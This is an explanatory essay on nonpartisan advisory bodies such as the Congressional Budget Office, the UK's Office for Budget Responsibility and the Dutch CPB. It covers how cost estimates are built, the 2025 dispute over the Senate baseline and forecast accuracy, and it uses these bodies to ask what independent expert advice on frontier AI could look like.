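# Nonpartisan expert advisory bodies and the oversight of frontier AI: design, credibility and limits

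## What are nonpartisan advisory bodies, and why do governments create them?

A nonpartisan advisory body is a public office of experts that supplies analysis to decision-makers of all parties and does not itself decide policy. Its staff may estimate what a tax cut would cost, forecast how much a government will borrow, or explain what a new technology can do and how it might go wrong. Politicians then decide, and they remain free to ignore what the experts told them. Four bodies in Washington and London give an idea of the range:

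- The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which dates from 1974, gives the US Congress its own budget and economic analysis.
- The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which dates from 2010, produces the UK government's official economic and fiscal forecasts.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor, and an official called the comptroller general heads it.
- The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on science and technology from 1972 until Congress defunded it in 1995.

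People in Washington are debating whether Congress now needs similar help with artificial intelligence (AI), because a few companies know far more than any legislator about the systems they build. Budget offices are the obvious model to study, since they have the longest record of supplying numbers that rival parties both use.

### How they differ from similar bodies

Most bodies of this kind deal with public money, and economists call them fiscal councils or independent fiscal institutions. The OECD (2013), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, declined to define them strictly because the existing ones vary so much. It instead describes them as publicly funded, independent bodies, under the legal authority of either the executive or the legislature, that provide nonpartisan oversight and analysis of fiscal policy and sometimes advice.

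A nonpartisan body is supposed to keep political influence out altogether, whereas a bipartisan one balances the parties against each other. People often confuse the two. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a Republican economist who directed CBO from 2003 to 2005, said in Statecraft's *How to Forecast the American Budget* that the office makes the call it believes to be correct rather than giving each side half.

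Bipartisan work in Washington usually happens through commissions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), Congress has set up more than 170 of them since 1989, including the one that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. Members of Congress appoint some or all of the commissioners, who study one problem, usually make recommendations, and disband. Commissions are attractive partly because commissioners can bargain in private. Five times, Congress had a commission draw up a list of military bases to close and then considered the list under fast-track rules, which spared individual members from defending or sacrificing the base in their own district. CBO, by contrast, is permanent and neither bargains nor makes recommendations.

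Unlike an advisory body, a regulator can make binding rules or grant and refuse permission. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* explains that the agency's cost estimates are only advisory, and the House and Senate budget committees do any enforcing. The estimates can still have more effect than "advisory" suggests, because Congress has attached procedural consequences to some of them.

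Advisers and auditors differ mostly in timing. Fiscal councils assess what a policy would do, while auditors review what a government has done. In 2019, for example, the Trump administration withheld almost $400 million in aid to Ukraine, and GAO later found that it had acted illegally. But GAO also looks ahead, through a science and technology team it set up in 2019 that does some of the work OTA used to do.

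Statistical agencies run the surveys and compile the national accounts that CBO's analysts use for their projections. A think tank may do analysis that looks just like CBO's, but it is a private organisation with no legal duty to serve anyone, and it can take sides. Holtz-Eakin now runs one, the centre-right American Action Forum. He presumably has the same skills he had at CBO, but he no longer works for Congress and may now advocate policies.

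### The problem of the better-informed party

Lawmakers constantly have to judge claims made by people who know more than they do. For example, a ministry that proposes a new benefit runs the existing ones, holds the records and employs the people who understand them. It also wants the proposal to pass, so legislators have reason to doubt its figures, but they have little evidence to check them against.

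The founding of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is the standard example of a legislature acting to reduce its dependence on the executive for information. A 1921 law required the president to send Congress a comprehensive budget every year and created the Bureau of the Budget (now the Office of Management and Budget) to help prepare it. Congress had no equivalent office and, according to CBO's own history, could not develop budget or economic information independently of the executive. It also could not look at the budget as a whole, because each of its committees passed its own piece. Joyce (2024), in *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50*, points out that the president's budget was therefore the only overall plan, and that its influence had grown for decades.

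President Richard Nixon signed bills that funded particular programmes and then refused to spend the money on the ones he opposed, a practice known as impoundment. Congress set up a joint committee in 1973 to study the problem, and its proposals grew into the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act. Nixon was in no position to resist the act, and he signed it on July 12, 1974, about a month before he resigned over the Watergate scandal. It restricted impoundment, gave each chamber a budget committee and created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

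Congress's dispute with Nixon was mainly about power, not the accuracy of budget figures. Congress could have passed only the limits on impoundment, but it also created an office of analysts. A legislature that wants to set its own priorities needs to know what they would cost, and at that point Congress could only ask the president's staff.

The House and Senate disagreed about what sort of office the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) should be. The House wanted it to produce cost estimates mechanically. Robert Reischauer, who later directed CBO, compared this idea to a manhole into which Congress would drop a bill and, after some grinding noises, get back a piece of paper with the cost. The Senate wanted broader policy analysis as well, and its candidate, the economist Alice Rivlin, became the first director on February 24, 1975.

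The act required Congress's leaders to choose a director without regard to party, but Holtz-Eakin says it did not require CBO itself to be nonpartisan. He credits Rivlin with the decisions that CBO would be nonpartisan rather than bipartisan, make its own economic forecast and not recommend policies. Copying the statute alone would therefore leave out some of what people admire about the office.

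### Three tests of useful advice

Sound analysis often goes unused, and researchers who study science advice have tried to explain why. In 2003 Cash, Clark and colleagues, in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, argued that information is more likely to lead to action when it has credibility, legitimacy and salience. The idea was not wholly new. William Clark, one of the authors, had proposed similar criteria with Giandomenico Majone in 1985. An earlier working paper by the same team, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), gives the fuller definitions:

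- **Credibility** is whether the people using the information think it is technically sound. Most of them cannot check it, so they go by signs such as who did the work and whether the organisation has been right before.
- **Legitimacy** is whether they think the process was fair and took account of their interests and concerns.
- **Salience** is whether the information bears on a choice they actually face, and reaches them in time. A flawless cost estimate that arrives the day after the vote fails here.

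Each audience judges these three qualities for itself, so the same report can pass with one audience and fail with another. Cash and colleagues also found that doing well on two of the qualities did not make up for doing badly on the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, had little effect because it addressed questions that the governments it was meant for had not asked. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put great effort into peer review in its early years, but participants from developing countries still objected that too few of their scientists took part.

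The tests can conflict, which causes most of the difficulty in designing an advisory body. If experts talk to politicians often, they learn which questions matter, but outsiders may suspect that the politicians are steering the answers. Experts who keep their distance look more independent, but they may end up working on questions that nobody needs answered.

The team studied water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, but no parliamentary budget offices, so its findings may not hold for other kinds of institution. It also did not try to determine how much credibility or legitimacy is enough. The three tests are best used as a checklist of what an institution might lack, and they cannot predict whether it will succeed.

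### Setting out options, and the limits of neutrality

CBO's refusal to make recommendations reflects a distinction between experts who advocate and experts who lay out choices, which the policy scholar Roger Pielke has done most to popularise. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) describes an "issue advocate" as someone who tries to narrow the options, often to one. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" tries to clarify or widen them and leaves the decision to whoever has the authority to make it. Pielke compares the broker to a travel website that lists the available flights without recommending a destination. He also describes a "science arbiter", who answers a decision-maker's specific factual questions.

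CBO is close to an arbiter when it estimates the cost of a bill, and it is a broker when it publishes its regular volumes of options for reducing the deficit. A commission that ends with recommendations is closer to an advocate. Pielke regards open advocacy as healthy in a democracy, but he objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which an expert presents a political preference as though the science required it. He thinks arbitration and brokering work best when a committee or an authoritative institution does them, because any one person has blind spots.

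Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy at Harvard, doubts that facts and values can ever be separated so neatly. In *Judgment Under Siege*, Jasanoff (2005) describes an American dispute over chemicals that might cause cancer. Regulators had to estimate the risk to humans from high-dose animal tests. They assumed that no level of exposure was safe, that they could extend the results in a straight line down to low doses, and that humans were as sensitive as the most sensitive test animal. Industry called these assumptions unscientific. They were partly scientific, but they were also deliberately cautious, and how cautious to be when the risk is uncertain depends on whom regulators choose to protect.

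In a 1983 report, the National Research Council, the advisory arm of the US National Academies, tried to separate science from policy by defining "risk assessment" as purely technical and leaving economic and social considerations to "risk management". Yet background studies for the same report found that risk assessment also required value judgments. Jasanoff concludes that experts and officials negotiate the boundary between science and policy as they go along. In her earlier research, participants in advisory committees were most satisfied when the committees discussed technical and value questions together and stayed answerable to the people their judgments affected.

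Budget analysis also involves judgments that data cannot settle. In 1994 CBO had to decide whether to count money passing through the regional health alliances in President Clinton's health plan as part of the federal budget. CBO had professional reasons for counting it, but the decision helped opponents portray the plan as a great expansion of government.

This seems to be a real problem for the travel-website analogy, because somebody has to choose which options to list and what to assume about each. It is less of a problem for the rule against recommendations. Being nonpartisan is a more modest and achievable standard than being value-free. An office that publishes its assumptions but makes no recommendation gives its critics specific assumptions to dispute, and it has no favoured outcome to defend.

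What people accept as fair also varies by country. According to Jasanoff, Americans look mainly at an expert's professional standing, the British at a person's record of public service, and Germans at whether a committee represents all the relevant interests. The OECD likewise warns countries against artificially copying one another's fiscal councils.

### Why lawmakers want advice on frontier AI

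Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, so it does not fall naturally under any single committee or agency.

To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, which may run to many billions, until its output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It appeals to people who draft laws because a company can calculate it before releasing a model, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Finding that out takes an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might give the model a hundred programs with known security flaws and count how many it exploits, or leave it to work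 alone and check whether it stays within its instructions.

The developer has the model first and can usually choose the tests and decide how much to publish. In an interview for Harvard Magazine's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*, Jasanoff listed seven questions to ask before leaving a matter to experts. The first is who posed the questions the experts are answering, and when a company tests its own model, the company poses them.

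Legislators have many AI proposals to consider. Transformer's 2026 article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counts 1,346 AI bills in 48 US states that year and describes a nearly 270-page draft federal framework for frontier models. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something about AI. Company-sponsored briefings supply much of the missing knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in the previous year, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though Google and Meta also lobby on many issues besides AI.

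What the companies tell Congress may be true, and they employ many of the people who understand the technology best, at salaries Congress cannot match. But a legislator who hears only from the companies is in roughly the same position as Congress in 1974, when another branch of government was better informed. The problem is harder now because the better-informed party is a set of private firms.

Other legislatures have done more to prepare. Germany kept its equivalent of OTA, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that Congress could fund its own offices at whatever level it liked. He thinks it holds back largely because voters already believe Congress has too many staff.

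## How does a budget office turn a bill into a number?

A cost estimate, or "score", is the difference between what CBO projects the government would spend and collect if the bill passed and what it projects under current law. Nearly all the work goes into making the two projections.

### The baseline

The baseline is the budget projection under current law. Each winter CBO publishes an economic forecast of variables such as income and interest rates, and uses it to project each major revenue source and every federal spending account over ten years. It usually revises the budget projections in the spring and again in the summer.

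The baseline is CBO's best estimate of what would happen if Congress left the law alone, though Congress rarely does. Mark Hadley, then CBO's deputy director, explained in *The Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* (2018) that the baseline is not a prediction. If a tax cut is due to end in December, the baseline shows the tax going back up in January, even if Congress is likely to renew the cut.

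Congress itself wrote many of the rules for the baseline, mostly in a 1985 budget law, and some of them depart from current law. CBO must assume that Social Security will pay every scheduled benefit even after its trust funds run out. It must also assume that certain spending programmes costing more than $50 million a year, including food stamps, will continue past their expiry dates, but it does not assume this for income tax cuts. Hadley says the $50 million rule makes the deficit projections more accurate, because Congress often does renew these programmes, but admits that it also makes renewal look free.

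CBO normally freezes the baseline while Congress is working on the year's bills. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, told Statecraft that scores are meant mainly to rank proposals correctly and are not forecasts. If analysts updated the baseline every month, they might tell Congress in March that one plan costs more than another and in June that it costs less. Because the baseline is frozen, the final score of a slow-moving bill can be well out of date. CBO made an exception in 2020, when the US lost 20 million jobs in a month. It issued a new baseline because it made no sense to score a stimulus bill against a projection with no recession in it. Holtz-Eakin says the office gets the Budget Committees' approval before making such a change.

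### From request to published estimate

The law requires CBO to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee of the House or Senate approves. Committees and party leaders can also request estimates at other stages, as can individual members who are willing to wait. CBO (2026) reports that it published 779 cost estimates in 2025 and received thousands of requests for informal help.

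CBO's informal help to committees may matter as much as its published scores. Committee staff can send CBO several versions of an idea before it is public. Analysts reply with confidential preliminary estimates, and the committee may redraft the bill in response before the public sees a score.

Analysts work from the text of the bill and ignore what its sponsors say they intend. The text often leaves gaps. In a primer on uncertainty, CBO (2025) gives the example of a 2019 bill that would have required the Department of Education to study the physical condition of every public school but did not specify how. Inspecting a large number of schools would have cost far more than combining existing records with visits to a sample, so analysts asked experts what the department would probably do and assumed that it would sample.

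Sometimes CBO must first decide whether money counts as federal, as it did with the Clinton health plan. It relies on precedent and on the 1967 report of a presidential commission. It generally counts the money if an outside body would use the government's sovereign power, pursue a governmental purpose or operate under significant federal control.

The analysts then gather evidence. CBO has a legal right to obtain data from federal agencies, and it also uses official statistics, published research and advice from outside experts. Companies sometimes volunteer information. While Congress was designing the Medicare drug benefit of 2003, drug companies showed CBO which products they were developing, and CBO signed nondisclosure agreements in return.

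In other cases nobody has the data. Another 2019 bill would have charged royalties on gold, silver and copper from federal land, but the government does not collect comprehensive figures on how much of these metals miners extract there. Analysts estimated the amount from a report on gold production in Nevada, national mineral statistics and maps of mine locations.

A budget office scoring a bill also has to allow for how people will respond to it, since a more generous benefit attracts more claimants. In 2012 the Supreme Court in effect let each state choose whether to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, so CBO had to revise its projections. It estimated what share of the affected population lived in states that would expand fully, partly or not at all, without trying to predict what each state would do.

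CBO ordinarily counts responses like these but assumes the bill won't change the size of the economy. "Dynamic" analysis also counts how faster or slower growth caused by the bill would affect the budget. By 2018 Congress had asked for dynamic analysis, where practicable, of any bill with gross budgetary effects of at least 0.25 percent of GDP in a single year.

CBO's final estimate is a single figure, because budget rules set limits in dollars and Congress cannot easily check a range against a limit. CBO aims to put that figure in the middle of the range of likely outcomes. In 2023, it had to estimate an unpredictable cost for a rail safety bill that would have helped communities pay for responding to spills of hazardous materials. From Department of Transportation records, CBO estimated about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, or roughly $18 million a year in response costs.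 Most spills would probably cost less than the average, and the worst could cost several times more.

For some bills, no such records exist. Holtz-Eakin had to score a federal backstop for insurers in case of a terrorist attack, without knowing when or where it would happen or what weapon would be used. No model existed, so his staff made a judgment based on research on past attacks.

Staff at several levels then review the estimate. Among other things, they check that it is consistent with the baseline and the economic forecast, so that two analysts don't assume different unemployment rates. CBO sends the finished estimate to the bill's sponsor and the relevant committees, and soon afterwards publishes it on its website with an explanation of how CBO produced it.

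For changes to the tax code, CBO must by law use estimates from the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), a committee of members from both chambers with its own expert staff. The "CBO score" of a big tax cut is therefore mostly JCT's work. CBO itself estimates spending, customs duties, and most fees and fines. For a large climate and health law in 2022, for example, JCT estimated the cost of the clean energy tax credits and CBO estimated the cost of the grants.

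### A worked example

Suppose a federal programme, permanent under current law, pays $1,000 a year to each of a million people, and CBO expects the number of recipients to grow by 50,000 a year. A bill would raise the payment to $1,200 from the second year. Evidence from similar programmes suggests the higher payment would attract 5 percent more claimants, but only from the third year, because people take time to hear about it. The programme and all the figures are invented.

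| Year | Baseline spending | Spending under the bill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,050 | 1,260 | 210 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1,386 | 286 |
| 4 | 1,150 | 1,449 | 299 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 1,512 | 312 |
| 6 | 1,250 | 1,575 | 325 |
| 7 | 1,300 | 1,638 | 338 |
| 8 | 1,350 | 1,701 | 351 |
| 9 | 1,400 | 1,764 | 364 |
| 10 | 1,450 | 1,827 | 377 |
| **Total** | **12,250** | **15,112** | **2,862** |

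In year 3 the baseline has 1.1 million recipients. The bill raises that by 5 percent to 1.155 million, and each recipient gets $1,200, for a total of $1,386 million. That is $286 million more than the baseline. Over ten years the bill costs about $2.9 billion.

Without the extra claimants, the score would have been $2,250 million. About a fifth of the score therefore depends on an estimate of how many people would sign up, and reasonable analysts can disagree about that estimate.

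The choice of baseline can matter far more. Suppose instead that the programme expires after year 5, and a bill extends it at the old rate of $1,000. The extension would pay the same people the same $6,750 million in years 6 to 10 whichever baseline is used. The budget office counts all of that money as a cost of the bill if the baseline shows the programme ending, and none of it if the baseline assumes renewal.

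### What gives the number force

CBO's estimates are only advisory, but procedural triggers give them force. These are rules that require an advisory body's analysis at a set point in a decision, or attach a consequence to its findings.

When a committee approves a bill, CBO must estimate its effect on the budget. A committee chair who expects an embarrassing figure therefore cannot avoid one by not asking for it. According to Hadley, CBO produced estimates for more than 95 percent of the bills that committees sent to the full House or Senate in the decade to 2018.

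Other rules can block a bill because of its effect on the budget. Congress's annual budget resolution sets limits on spending and revenue, but these are enforced only if a member raises a point of order, which is a formal objection that the rules forbid the bill or part of it. The Budget Committees judge whether the bill's figures break the limits. They may use CBO's estimates for this but do not have to.

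These rules matter most in reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the party in power has a strong reason to put as much as it can into a reconciliation bill. The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, limits what the bill can include. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), a provision must, among other things, change spending or revenue, and it must not add to the deficit in years beyond those the bill covers unless something else in the same part of the bill pays for it. A provision that fails comes out of the bill unless 60 senators vote to override the rule.

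CBO's scores supply much of the evidence for these points of order. In 1996 the Senate Finance Committee had instructions to save about $98 billion over six years as part of a welfare bill. CBO's score showed that the committee had only partly met its targets, so every provision in its section that raised spending or cut revenue was open to a point of order. Under a 1993 Senate precedent, a provision may survive even if CBO cannot estimate how much it would change spending or revenue, as long as CBO can confirm that it would change one or the other.

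The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 can trigger automatic spending cuts when new laws add to the deficit. The president's Office of Management and Budget, not CBO, runs that system. It estimates the average yearly increase in deficits over five years and over ten, and any cut equals the larger of the two averages (CBO, 2025).

### The 2025 dispute over the baseline

Many of the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025, and Republicans wanted to make them permanent. They held 53 Senate seats, so they needed to use reconciliation. Brookings' *What are budget baselines* put the cost of extending the cuts at $4 trillion over ten years against a current-law baseline. Against that baseline, permanent cuts would also have added to deficits after the tenth year, which the Byrd rule prohibits in a reconciliation bill, so Republicans would have had to find offsetting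 savings or let the cuts expire again.

A "current policy" baseline removes both problems. It assumes that expiring provisions continue, and extending them therefore costs nothing in any year.

Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, chose this baseline. In his statement, the Senate Budget Committee's *Chairman Graham*, he claimed the authority to do so under section 312 of the 1974 budget act. That year's budget resolution also allowed him to adjust the baseline for current tax policy. JCT estimated the effect of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 law, and CBO and JCT then measured the new bill against a baseline that already included them. CBO scored the bill against its ordinary baseline as well, so each version of the bill had two scores:

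| Version | Change in ten-year deficits, current-law baseline | Change in ten-year deficits, Graham's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Senate text, late June | up $3.3 trillion | down $508 billion |
| Law enacted on July 4 | up $3.4 trillion | down $366 billion |

Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reported both figures for the Senate text, and the Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025) reported both for the final law. The two figures for the final law differ by almost $3.8 trillion because the calculations use different starting points, although the taxes people pay under the law are the same in both.

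Jeff Merkley, the committee's senior Democrat, asked CBO about the tax-writing committee's part of the bill. Phillip Swagel, CBO's director, replied in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) that against the ordinary baseline it would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits over the decade and continue adding to them after 2034. He added in a footnote that on Graham's baseline it would reduce deficits by $0.3 trillion and not increase them after 2034. The Byrd rule's test depended on the years after 2034, so the choice of baseline determined whether this part of the bill passed it.

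On June 30 the Senate voted 53 to 47 to let Graham use his baseline, Deseret News (2025) reported. According to The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies*, Bill Hagerty, the Republican senator then presiding, announced that the chair had to rely on the Budget Committee's determinations. He would not uphold a budgetary objection to the bill unless Graham said there was a violation.

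The case for measuring against current policy is reasonable. Few people expected Congress to let the tax cuts lapse, and the White House (2026) argues that a baseline that includes them is a better benchmark for policy changes. Under the $50 million rule, the baseline already assumes that many expiring spending programmes will continue.

But that comparison is incomplete. When Congress creates a temporary programme to which the $50 million rule applies, the first score includes the later years, so it is fair to leave them out when Congress renews the programme. The original score of the 2017 tax cuts left out the later years because, on paper, the cuts were due to expire. Switching baselines in 2025 meant that those years never appeared in an official score used to enforce the Senate's rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren compared the switch to telling a landlord that a second year in an apartment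 should be free because it only extends the lease. Roll Call (2025) noted that CBO had used current law as its statutory scoring method for 40 years.

CBO published both results and labelled them clearly, so anyone could find the conventional figure, but it had no say over which one the Senate would use. A budget trigger is weak if the people it is meant to constrain can choose the baseline, and in the Senate a majority and its committee chairman controlled that choice. The pay-as-you-go law was harder to get around because the statute sets its baseline. The White House acknowledges that its tallies under that law include the cost of extending the tax cuts, although it objects to the baseline.

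### How the British and Dutch offices differ

The OBR produces the forecast that the British government itself uses, while CBO works for Congress. The OBR has around 50 officials under a three-member committee, compared with about 270 people at CBO.

Before 2010 the UK Treasury made its own forecasts and the chancellor, the finance minister, signed them off. These forecasts were consistently too optimistic, according to the Institute for Government's *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)*. The OBR now forecasts the economy and the public finances at least twice a year, for at least five years ahead, and the Treasury no longer produces its own forecast. The chancellor can still legally reject the OBR's figures and use different assumptions. In the United States, the president's budget office and CBO each publish a forecast, and neither is official for everyone.

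The OBR also judges whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules, such as a target for debt. The government writes those rules and can change them. Still, a small revision to the forecast can determine whether a chancellor has money to spare under them, so the OBR's figures can have large political consequences. CBO's figures rarely have such consequences without a vote or a point of order.

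In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced a large package of tax cuts without asking the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) for a forecast, although the OBR had said it was ready to provide one. A change in the law that took effect in October 2024 is meant to ensure that the OBR assesses any "fiscally significant" measure even if the chancellor does not ask. Temporary measures in response to an emergency are exempt.

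The Dutch counterpart is the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, known as CPB. Its former head, Laura van Geest, and the former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf compared the three offices at a House of Commons Treasury Committee hearing, *The OBR* (2026). The Dutch government must use CPB's economic forecast but can make its own budget forecast from it. CPB reports whether spending is above the agreed ceiling, and a separate body, the State Council, decides whether any breach is acceptable.

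CPB is best known for costing election manifestos. Parties choose whether to take part, and those that do must describe their policies in great detail over several months. Van Geest said that a party can lose an election by handling the exercise badly but hardly ever wins one by handling it well. Dutch governments are coalitions, and she said parties found it easier to compromise after going through the process. CPB also publishes booklets of possible policies and their likely effects, taking care to include policies that would appeal to every kind of party.

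Both witnesses doubted that the OBR should copy the manifesto work. Van Geest had led an official review of the OBR, and the people she consulted feared that such work would make the office look partisan. Elmendorf pointed out that CBO scores policies written in legislative language, whereas campaign promises are rarely so clear. An office that has to fill in the missing details partly designs the policy it is supposed to judge.

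| Office | Whom it serves | Is its forecast official? | What gives its figures force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | Both parties in Congress | No | Required estimates of bills, and budget rules that the Budget Committees enforce |
| OBR | The government, while also answering to Parliament | Yes, for the economy and the public finances | Judgments against the government's own fiscal rules, and a required assessment of major measures |
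| CPB | The government, and parties that submit manifestos | Yes, for the economy | The government's duty to use its economic forecast, and parties' willingness to take part |

In one recent round of manifesto costings, the Dutch CPB also tried giving parties up or down arrows instead of precise figures. Van Geest said the parties soon realised that a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 was enough to earn an upward arrow. She and Elmendorf were sceptical of a British proposal to replace pass-or-fail fiscal rules with traffic lights, because someone still has to decide where green turns to yellow, and politicians will aim for that point.

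## Why do opposing politicians accept the same figures?

Politicians accept CBO's figures partly because they trust the office and partly because congressional rules leave them little choice. Outsiders can't easily tell these reasons apart, since a senator who quotes a cost estimate may believe it, need it to pass a bill, or both.

CBO had no reputation when it opened in 1975. Philip Joyce, a professor of public policy, worked there in the 1990s and later wrote its history. In a talk published in Brookings' *The Congressional Budget Office at 40* (2015), he credits CBO's reputation to some early disagreements with presidents, the standards that Alice Rivlin set and later directors kept, and the Budget Committees, which protected the office because they needed it.

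Luck also played a part. The American Prospect (2020) recounts that the House wanted an official from the president's budget office as the first director, and that the chairman of its Budget Committee refused to nominate a woman. Rivlin got the job only after a scandal brought down another committee chairman and the resulting reshuffle gave the Budget Committee a new head.

### How CBO earned trust

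Rivlin hired people for their technical skill. Brookings (2016), summarising Joyce's research, lists this among the choices that established the office as nonpartisan. The staff also stayed when directors left. After Robert Reischauer's term ended in 1995, Wall Street Journal op-eds named individual analysts and urged the next director to get rid of the "Keynesians", economists who favour government spending to fight recessions. Joyce told The American Prospect that the campaign failed.

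CBO's economists do have opinions. Rivlin once called supporters of supply-side economics, who argued that tax cuts could pay for themselves, an "extreme right-wing claque" in a memo that conservatives read into the congressional record. She later became a prominent advocate of cutting deficits. CBO also recruits mostly from mainstream economics departments, so its models rarely include unorthodox theories, whichever party their proponents support.

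In *Testimony on oversight of the Congressional Budget Office* (2018), Rivlin called the rule against policy recommendations her most important contribution to the office's credibility. Someone at CBO once told Joyce that when people ask whether a bill is a good idea, the office tells them how much the bill costs.

The rule's drawback is that Congress hears far more about costs than benefits. A treatment that helps people live longer, for example, also adds to federal spending because they spend more years on Medicare. Even so, Joyce (2021), in *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress*, advised against asking CBO for full cost-benefit analyses. Benefits are even harder to express in dollars than costs, and he thought that publishing a verdict on whether a bill was worth its cost would come very close to recommending it.

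CBO gained much of its credibility by disappointing its own director's party. When Rivlin questioned the numbers in President Ford's budget in 1975, Republicans assumed she did it because she was a Democrat. That became much harder to believe in 1977, when CBO also criticized the energy plan of President Carter, a Democrat. CBO disputed the Reagan administration's optimistic economic forecast in 1981 and helped defeat the Clinton health plan in 1994. In 2017, under Keith Hall, a Republican, it projected that 27 million people would lose health insurance if his party repealed the Affordable Care Act. Joyce suggests checking whether a director gets angry phone calls from both parties. This is a sensible test of partisanship, though an office could also anger both parties with inaccurate estimates.

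Who sees the results first also matters. CBO publishes its finished estimates for everyone. *A proposal for reforming the UK's fiscal policy process* (Sousa, 2025) describes how, before Britain's November 2025 budget, the Treasury selectively briefed journalists about the OBR's unpublished forecasts for more than three months while the OBR stayed silent. The paper cites 14 Financial Times articles as evidence.

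After the budget, the OBR took the unusual step of writing to Parliament's Treasury Committee to correct the record. David Miles, one of its leaders, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's inquiry *The UK's fiscal framework* (2025) that newspapers had wrongly reported the office finding extra money for the government at the last minute. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, told the Treasury Committee that a forecast so important to financial markets should go "to no one or to everyone". It suggested publishing the forecast before the budget, without the new measures, much as the Dutch CPB does each spring and August.

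CBO explains its methods in advance when it can. In 2008, expecting a debate on health reform, it published a guide to how it would treat features such as mandatory insurance and limits on premiums. Legislators could then design their bills knowing roughly how CBO would score them, and it was harder for anyone to complain that the office had invented a rule to defeat a particular bill. Joyce says CBO knows its estimates will be wrong but tries to keep its errors consistent, so that Congress can still compare one bill with another.

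CBO also publishes data behind its projections of large programmes and invites outsiders to criticise its work. In autumn 2025, an economist from Imperial College London discussed CBO's method for forecasting productivity, and one from Morgan Stanley discussed CBO's preliminary economic forecast, according to *CBO's Panel of Economic Advisers Agenda* (2025).

### How accurate are the forecasts?

After each fiscal year ends, CBO compares its projections with what the government actually spent and collected. It first adjusts the projections for laws passed in the meantime, and it posts the data on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its main measure is the average absolute error, which is the average size of the misses regardless of direction. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) reports these averages for the "budget year", which usually begins a few months after the spring projection:

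| | Average absolute error in past years | Error for 2025, from the June 2024 projection |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 percent | 6 percent too low |
| Outlays (spending) | 3 percent | 2 percent too low |
| Deficit | 1.1 percent of GDP | 0.7 percent of GDP too high |

These errors are small relative to the whole budget but large relative to the deficit, because the deficit is the difference between spending and revenue, which are both much bigger. In 2025, 1.1 percent of GDP was roughly $330 billion, nearly a fifth of that year's deficit.

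CBO's biggest error in 2025 was on tariff revenue. In January it projected that customs duties would bring in $76 billion, and the government collected $195 billion. (The report's tables list $76 billion as the June 2024 projection and imply about $81 billion for January, but the projection was well over $100 billion too low either way.) CBO had based its January figure on the tariffs in force on January 17, three days before Donald Trump returned to office and began raising them.

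Under a long-standing agreement with the Budget Committees, CBO leaves a change in administrative policy out of its baseline until the administration has taken a clear, official and public action that sets out the details. CBO therefore did not try to anticipate higher tariffs, even though Trump had campaigned on them. By convention, it still counts the resulting gap between projected and actual revenue as an error, because the effects of such changes can be hard to separate from everything else that affects revenue.

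CBO's January projection overstated the 2025 deficit by $101 billion. Excluding customs duties, it understated the deficit by only $13 billion. The rule against predicting policy therefore made CBO look much less accurate than it was on the things it was trying to predict. I think the rule is still worth keeping, because an office that guessed which campaign promises a president would keep would soon have to defend political judgments.

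The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) also compares its economic forecasts with those of successive administrations and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (2023) covers about four decades, and some of its results are below, in percentage points. A positive average error means that the forecasts were too high on average.

| Forecast | Measure | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
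|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth over two years | Average error | about 0 | 0.3 | about 0 |
| | Average absolute error | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Economic growth over five years | Average error | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| | Average absolute error | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Short-term interest rates over five years | Average error | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| | Average absolute error | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Administrations have been more optimistic about growth than CBO, but CBO has been only modestly more accurate. It has done no better than private forecasters, and its interest rate forecasts were further off than the White House's. Its projections of the next year's deficit have been about as accurate as those of the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). This suggests that CBO's reputation does not rest on better forecasting. However, OMB's forecasts might have been worse without CBO to contradict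 them. Joyce believes that CBO has kept the executive branch more honest, but comparing the two agencies' errors cannot show whether he is right.

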